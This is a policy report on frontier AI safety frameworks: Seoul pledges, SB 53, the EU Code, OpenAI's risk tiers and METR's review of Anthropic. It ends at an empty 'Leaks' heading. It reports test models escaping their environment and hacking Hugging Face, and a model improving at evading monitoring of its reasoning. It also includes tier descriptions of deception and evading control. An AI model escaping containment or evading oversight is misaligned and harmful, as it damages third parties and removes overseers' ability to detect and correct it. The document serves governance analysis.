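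Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models but cannot yet show that it has contained the risk, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. In other cases it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company has paused general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI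 models to improve safety* (2026).

The policy requires none of these specific steps. The public would notice if Anthropic broke its pause on releases, but the public has to take the company's word for the training delay and the 14-day wait. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees, and they may be able to check the delay and the wait. A government register could record when a training run began, but not when it would have begun without the delay.

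### Who kept the Seoul pledge

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung Electronics, bring the total to the eight that Zhang and colleagues count as having broken the promise. These eight include all three Chinese signatories.

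Zhang and colleagues' June 2026 paper uses the count from December, so some of the eight may have published a framework since. A company may also give a framework to European officials under the EU's code of practice, but this alone would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

The pledge also covered more than publishing a document, and counting documents cannot show whether the companies followed their own procedures. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results.

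### Chinese frameworks and commitments

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a template for developers to adopt. Neither organisation signed the Seoul commitments. The framework sets two warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release, so the term is weaker here than in the Beijing statement, whose signatories wanted no system ever to cross one.

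One red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The framework links it to particular tests of biological knowledge and to predictions, made before training starts, of a model's abilities. This is more specific than much of what the Seoul signatories have published, but the framework binds only companies that adopt it.

The state-backed AI Industry Alliance drew up separate Chinese industry commitments in December 2024. The signatories, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models before release, to keep testing them afterwards, including by simulated attack, and to have a system for fixing weaknesses. Neither the original commitments nor the July 2025 update ties specific safeguards to specific model abilities, so they are not if-then commitments.

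Firms may be doing more than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves but did not publish the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk tests. They recommend that Chinese regulators require safety frameworks, which would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of China's existing emergency system.

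### The SaferAI scores

For the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of zero means a company did not mention the subject, and 100% means it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than discretionary ones. Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

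| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
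| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practice from every peer | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

A company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from its peers' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks by copying existing provisions, especially on governance. The best provisions on risk analysis would together score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyse these risks well.

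Risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, was among the weakest areas, with every company scoring below 25%. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept, so a reader cannot tell whether it would tolerate a one-in-ten chance or only a one-in-a-million chance, which call for very different precautions.

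The researchers also found much discretionary wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and often promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them. Some tied their standards to those of competitors. For example, Anthropic's framework at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection. If several companies have such a clause, one company's lapse can loosen the rules for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

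Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and none scored above 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. None of the companies promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

The scores apply only to documents, so a company with careful staff and a vague framework can score below one that makes strong promises and breaks them. Companies also earn points for having a process, whatever its quality, and could do so by setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. The standard comes from industries with decades of experience, and Stelling and colleagues present it as an aspiration, so a low score does not show that a company is careless by the norms of its own field. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings vary with what the assessor counts. Meta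 narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, while the AI Lab Watch project, which looked at more than the framework, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

### Learning or retreat

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a promise of outside testing for its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may notify" them. The August version omitted the capability thresholds in the February draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds for hacking.

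Google DeepMind replaced a numerical example of dangerous acceleration, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, with a reference to "historical rates". It removed the names of the councils that reviewed decisions, and it allowed itself to consider how much risk its models added relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company publishes. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is so without the companies' reasons, which the Seoul text required them to give.

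Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and explained why. Version 3 removed the promise that the company would pause regardless of what others did. It substituted nonbinding public goals, regular risk reports, and outside review in some cases.

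Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. Politics in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was not currently possible. It added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

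METR's policy director took the change as evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic AI risks, according to Zhang and colleagues. The director feared that the lack of clear thresholds could allow a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows gradually and no single step prompts a response. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was more favourable. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

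Revisions since then have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when reports contain redactions, but it also stopped sharing completely unredacted reports with all regular staff, instead guaranteeing them to at least 200 employees.

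Both sides have a case, because Anthropic gave up a promise and offered more information in return. The promise was weaker than it looked, since the company had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined and had kept the right to lower them if competitors went ahead. But outsiders could still hold the company to it. If Anthropic had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, the old policy would have required it to pause training more capable models. When it met the research threshold in November 2026, the delay it announced was voluntary, and it could have ended the delay early without breaking the new policy.

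In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he now wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits of AI companies, and that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

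## Laws that hold companies to the frameworks they publish

California and the European Union now attach legal consequences to some of the promises in companies' safety frameworks. Each company writes its own rules, publishes them or sends them to officials, and then has to follow them. Neither jurisdiction has written detailed technical rules for AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) that in California it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that companies must then follow through.

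Under a law of this kind, if a company writes that it will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a dangerous virus, and then releases one without the test, the state's lawyers only have to compare what the company did with what it wrote. They need not prove that the model was dangerous, or even that the test was worth doing. Legislators also need not predict which tests will matter in two years. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says lawmakers chose this approach because the companies understood their systems best and because no bill was likely to pass unless it built on what the industry already did. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, thinks the approach is failing.

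### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53. That bill would have required safety tests of some models before release.

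"Large frontier developers" must have a framework. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above a compute threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue has lighter duties, even if its model is as capable as OpenAI's.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and clearly publish a framework for its frontier models, and review it at least once a year, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The framework must cover, among other subjects, the thresholds the company uses to recognise dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use. The law covers catastrophic risks, which roughly means risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths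 or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the company also publishes a transparency report summarising its assessment of these risks. It sends some further reports to the state in confidence.

Under the California law, a company may still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would allow changes like those xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025, but the companies would have to explain them.

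Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The law firm Steptoe's examples of violations include failing to publish or update the framework, make the required disclosures, or report a critical safety incident. A company also violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. Employees may be the most likely to notice such failures, because the state has no inspectors to look for them and much of what a framework covers happens inside the company. The law protects employees who report problems and lets them sue if the company retaliates.

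In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had fought Wiener's first bill and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session, which left legislators little time to pass the change.

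### The European Union's Code of Practice

Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale dangers, whatever they promise in their own documents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this obligation. Signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among those that had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

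Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, along with a report on each model. It has to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. In California, by contrast, anyone can read the document that binds the company.

The Code is also more specific than SB 53 about what a framework should contain. It requires every signatory to consider the four usual risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. For each, the company normally defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model ability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A framework hosted by METR (2025) defines such tiers for each risk, describes the safeguards needed at each tier, explains how to decide whether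 the remaining risk is acceptable, and estimates when models may reach the higher tiers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times the most that California can seek for one violation. The Commission can also conclude that a framework is too weak to control the risks, even if the company followed it fully. California's Attorney General has no comparable power over a framework that covers the required subjects.

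### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed its own bill, SB 315. According to The Next Web, OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois versions, which have stronger requirements than California's.

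President Trump's administration wants to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would override those laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, minimum standards or independent checks. If Congress had followed them, the duty in SB 53 would have disappeared without a replacement.

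OpenAI has proposed keeping the duty and moving it to the federal level. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for what it calls "reverse federalism", which would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security + Technology. The blueprint came out the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and at about the same time as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress was still deadlocked in August, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expected a national law early in 2027, after a new Congress arrives.

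### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied in Fortune (2026) that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. Gallagher points out, however, that the company had acknowledged it had no robust way to test for it.

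On 28 May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI prepared under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as the company's own policy, which OpenAI says may go beyond legal requirements. If only the new document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaching the older, better-known one may no longer violate the law.

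The new framework covers the Code's four risks. For loss of control it describes three tiers:

| Tier | Ability | Deception and control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long and complex tasks | Can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
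| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

Over the next four months OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In mid-September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026, because the company had not assigned any of these models a tier in any category. The system cards did rate the models under the Preparedness Framework, and they rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But that framework has no category for loss of control, and the gap was conspicuous because Hugging Face had been attacked two months earlier. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

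The document's wording falls short of a promise to give every model a tier in all four categories, though both the allegation and the news reports treat it as one. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for manipulation, calling its approach there exploratory, and warned that most of the loss-of-control tiers might change substantially. But it was firmer about how it decides whether to accept a risk, writing "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", and it promised to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports. OpenAI could argue that it did review the tiers and never promised to publish the result.

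The allegation is strongest on loss of control. For hacking, a reader can match the "critical" rating to the governance framework's third tier, since both describe models that carry out advanced attacks on their own. The Preparedness Framework's rating for AI self-improvement covers part of loss of control, but the framework has no equivalent rating for deception or evasion. If OpenAI assessed a model's ability to deceive people and evade control, it should have published something a reader could recognise as that assessment, given the promise to publish details.

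OpenAI does not appear to have changed its practice. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again arranges the assessment by the Preparedness Framework's categories. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra critical for cybersecurity, and high for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also reported that the model was better than its predecessor at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. That finding is directly relevant to the second loss-of-control tier, which requires reliable evasion across several methods, so an explicit rating would have told readers how close to it OpenAI thought the model was.

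California does not appear to have acted on the allegation by early December. Its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is based on unfair competition and nuisance law. No court has yet had to decide how much a phrase like "where appropriate" weakens a promise.

### Whether the law rewards vagueness

One company might promise not to release any model that helps novices in more than a fifth of tests on biological weapons, while another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both release a model that helps in half the tests, only the first has broken the law, so a lawyer advising either company would recommend the vaguer wording.

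xAI's experience could serve as a warning to anyone thinking of publishing a number. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Gallagher could show the conflict by setting one figure beside another. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities", and its case was harder to settle. In February 2026 an updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and that additional tests had confirmed the new mode was safe.

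Companies may already be drafting with the law in mind. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, although it already had its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic's best-known promises, about delaying development and regular risk reports, are in the voluntary policy, so breaking one would not by itself violate SB 53. OpenAI made a similar split five months later. Both splits are what one would expect if the law encouraged cautious drafting, but two companies are a small sample, and each had a plausible reason to keep a legal document separate from a research policy that it revises often.

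SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a company cannot leave out thresholds or internal use. But the law mostly requires the company to describe its approach to each subject, and a vague description still counts. Gallagher calls the minimum contents in these laws rare, weak or underspecified. The EU Code constrains wording better, because tiers have to be measurable and the AI Office can object to a framework with too little detail. Even so, OpenAI published no tiers for manipulation, which suggests that officials will have to press companies if they want such gaps filled. The Code does let a company use another test of acceptable risk where tiers are unsuitable.

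SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule does not depend on precise promises, so a company that writes "we apply appropriate safeguards" and applies none could violate it. Proving a violation would require evidence from inside the company, which whistleblower protections may help to supply.

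Concern for their reputation could also discourage companies from writing vague frameworks. Steptoe warns its clients that they risk losing public goodwill as well as facing penalties. SB 53 makes every large developer publish on the same subjects, so critics can compare the frameworks, as SaferAI did with those of the Seoul companies. Anthropic has kept its more detailed policy public even though, on Gallagher's account, a thinner document meets its legal duty, which is some evidence that companies value being seen to promise more than they must. But the companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a framework suffered no obvious loss of business.

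The fine is unlikely to affect OpenAI's decisions much. Gallagher compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. If each of the three disputed releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. A finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more than the fine, by damaging its standing with large customers and with legislators considering stricter rules. But a vague framework makes it harder to bring the case that such a finding requires.

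Some people doubt that precise promises would be better. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, says the law's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Precision can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had given in to it. A legal penalty for crossing a threshold would add to that pressure, and the company itself measures whether it has crossed one.

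Gallagher draws the opposite conclusion, that someone other than the companies should write the standards. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision and separate firms audit companies against them. In a related proposal, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would have the government define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Gallagher thinks outside audits alone would not be enough. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow.

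## What developers tell governments and what they tell the public

A company that follows its published framework still decides how much of the evidence outsiders see. In the seventh paragraph of their commitments, the Seoul companies promise to be open about how they carry out the first six, which cover thresholds, safeguards and decisions to stop, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets. Under the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments released, companies should share the details they hold back with trusted actors, including their home government or a body it appoints, "as appropriate".

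Companies may withhold information only "insofar as" publishing it would do harm, so a company that keeps one dangerous test result private should still publish the others. For trade secrets, it must weigh the harm of publishing against the benefit to society, but the wording is unclear on whether it must do the same for information that increases risk. The company does the weighing itself and need not tell anyone that it has withheld something. Computer Weekly called the promise of public transparency limited because of this exception.

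California's SB 53 has stricter rules on redaction. Under the law, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### The case for two channels

Publication lets anyone check a company's claims, including people the company would not have chosen as reviewers. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 because OpenAI's safety framework and system cards were both public. Employees also read what their company publishes, and may recognise a false statement that they would not see in a confidential letter to a ministry.

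However, some details are also useful to people who want to cause harm. If a company finds that its model can guide a novice through most of the steps of growing a virus, both officials preparing a defence and terrorists would want to know which steps those are and which questions got past the model's filters.

Companies also withhold information to keep it from rivals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A competitor that learned which training method had worked could copy it, so companies have an ordinary business reason for secrecy. But Anthropic has also withheld information on the ground that it could accelerate other developers, which many people would consider a danger in itself. This makes the two exceptions in the Seoul text hard to tell apart. A company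 that thinks any help to its rivals is dangerous could withhold nearly all its research because publishing it would "increase risk".

Confidential disclosure avoids both problems and also lets officials compare reports from several companies. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the reports are accurate or whether officials act on them.

### What the public and governments receive

Most of what developers tell the public is voluntary or released on a schedule they set themselves. They give governments a mix of voluntary and compulsory information.

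| Information | Who receives it | Contents | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, who decides | Covers models in general; companies revise it as they choose |
| System card | Public | Test results and known risks of one model | Normally with the model's release |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Public, with redactions | Why the company believes continuing is justified | Every three to six months |
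| Tests by national institutes | The government concerned | Results of officials' own tests on the model | Before release, by agreement with the company |
| Summaries under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Model reports under the EU Code | European AI Office | Tests, safeguards, reasons for accepting the remaining risk | By the time the model goes on the European market |

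Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. They cannot leave something out because it is a trade secret, but the AI Act obliges officials to keep trade secrets confidential. The California summaries contain less because they cover only what the company has assessed. If the assessment is superficial, the summary will be too. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and rivals cannot use it to request copies.

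Britain relies on agreement with developers. On 3 December 2026 a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told MPs that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But Washington had blocked early access to American models until October. Members of Parliament are also unsure what information the government receives. In a September letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

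### Models at work inside the company

Companies use their most capable models themselves before anyone outside can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, described two main dangers of this practice. A model with harmful tendencies could take part in the research that produces its successors, and people could lose control of it before the public knew it existed. A company could also use its internal models to gain great power without anyone outside noticing. Apollo wanted companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal use and to share some information about it with selected outsiders, including governments.

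METR had made a related argument in January 2025, that testing a model before release is not an adequate way to manage its risks. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a clear example, since OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out, and a system card published with their release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

Data on unreleased models can also change conclusions about the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its progress had jumped once but not otherwise sped up. Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate and, in Mowshowitz's view, makes that argument untenable. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR dated each model by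 the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Some companies have let outsiders examine their internal models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR tested these models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their written reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then had a say over which non-public evidence METR could use in public.

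The legal duties are less suited to internal use than to public release. A European model report is due when a model goes on the market, so a model used only for its developer's own research will generally not need one. SB 53 does cover internal use, but its summaries are due every three months, which is a long interval if AI is speeding up its own development. A company progressing twice as fast as before would make six months' worth of progress at its old pace between summaries.

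### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-documented outside check on a company's reports about itself took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. The team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

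Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the same data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

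Readers cannot check much beyond the benchmark figures, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information on most of the key evidence. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Benchmark scores describe how fast Anthropic has progressed. The public knows least about the forecasts and bottlenecks that bear on whether it will speed up further, and a government would need that information most for planning.

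Anthropic also influenced the assessment by dropping a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It did this midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

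### The public and private versions of one report

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. In the public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low. It added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had put the figure at roughly two.

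Anthropic's published sentence was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But its own threshold for dramatic acceleration was exactly two, so it mattered a great deal that the company thought it might already be there, and readers of the public version could not know this. This is a common weakness of self-reporting. Without lying, a company can choose the side of an uncertain number that sounds better, and only someone who has seen the uncertainty will notice.

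Companies also make plain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one employee's missing answer to a survey question as a "no". The survey was small, and METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR (2026) had been more favorable a month or two earlier, when it read an unredacted report on whether the same model might sabotage people's work and found the evidence generally clear.

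Even a heavily redacted review can be useful to people who see nothing else. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's public assessment with Anthropic's published threshold and concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works for METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. That same week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later it announced that it had. This sequence does not prove that METR's findings changed the company's mind, but within days investors and the public learned something that the August report had given them little reason to suspect.

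The value of such a review depends on the reviewer's terms, and METR's terms with Anthropic varied during 2026. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Six researchers received company laptops and office space, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over what they publish. It can still demand redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

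The November assessment began two months before that announcement, and Anthropic could redact much more from it than the new categories would allow. Future reviews may therefore contain more evidence. It is unclear whether the new categories would cover estimates of algorithmic progress, which were among the items missing in November.

### A parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

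The committee replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne conceded that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not rule out "confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument follows the logic of the seventh Seoul paragraph, but the paragraph gives him little basis for insisting, because Anthropic's home government is American and each company decides which other actors it trusts. Anthropic could reasonably answer that trade secrets would be less safe with a committee of politicians than with METR's team on company laptops. Access also differs within the British state, where officials at the AI Security Institute test Anthropic's models but the MPs who scrutinise the government cannot read a report about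 the company. In the United States, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would replace the company's judgement with a legal order.

### Leaks

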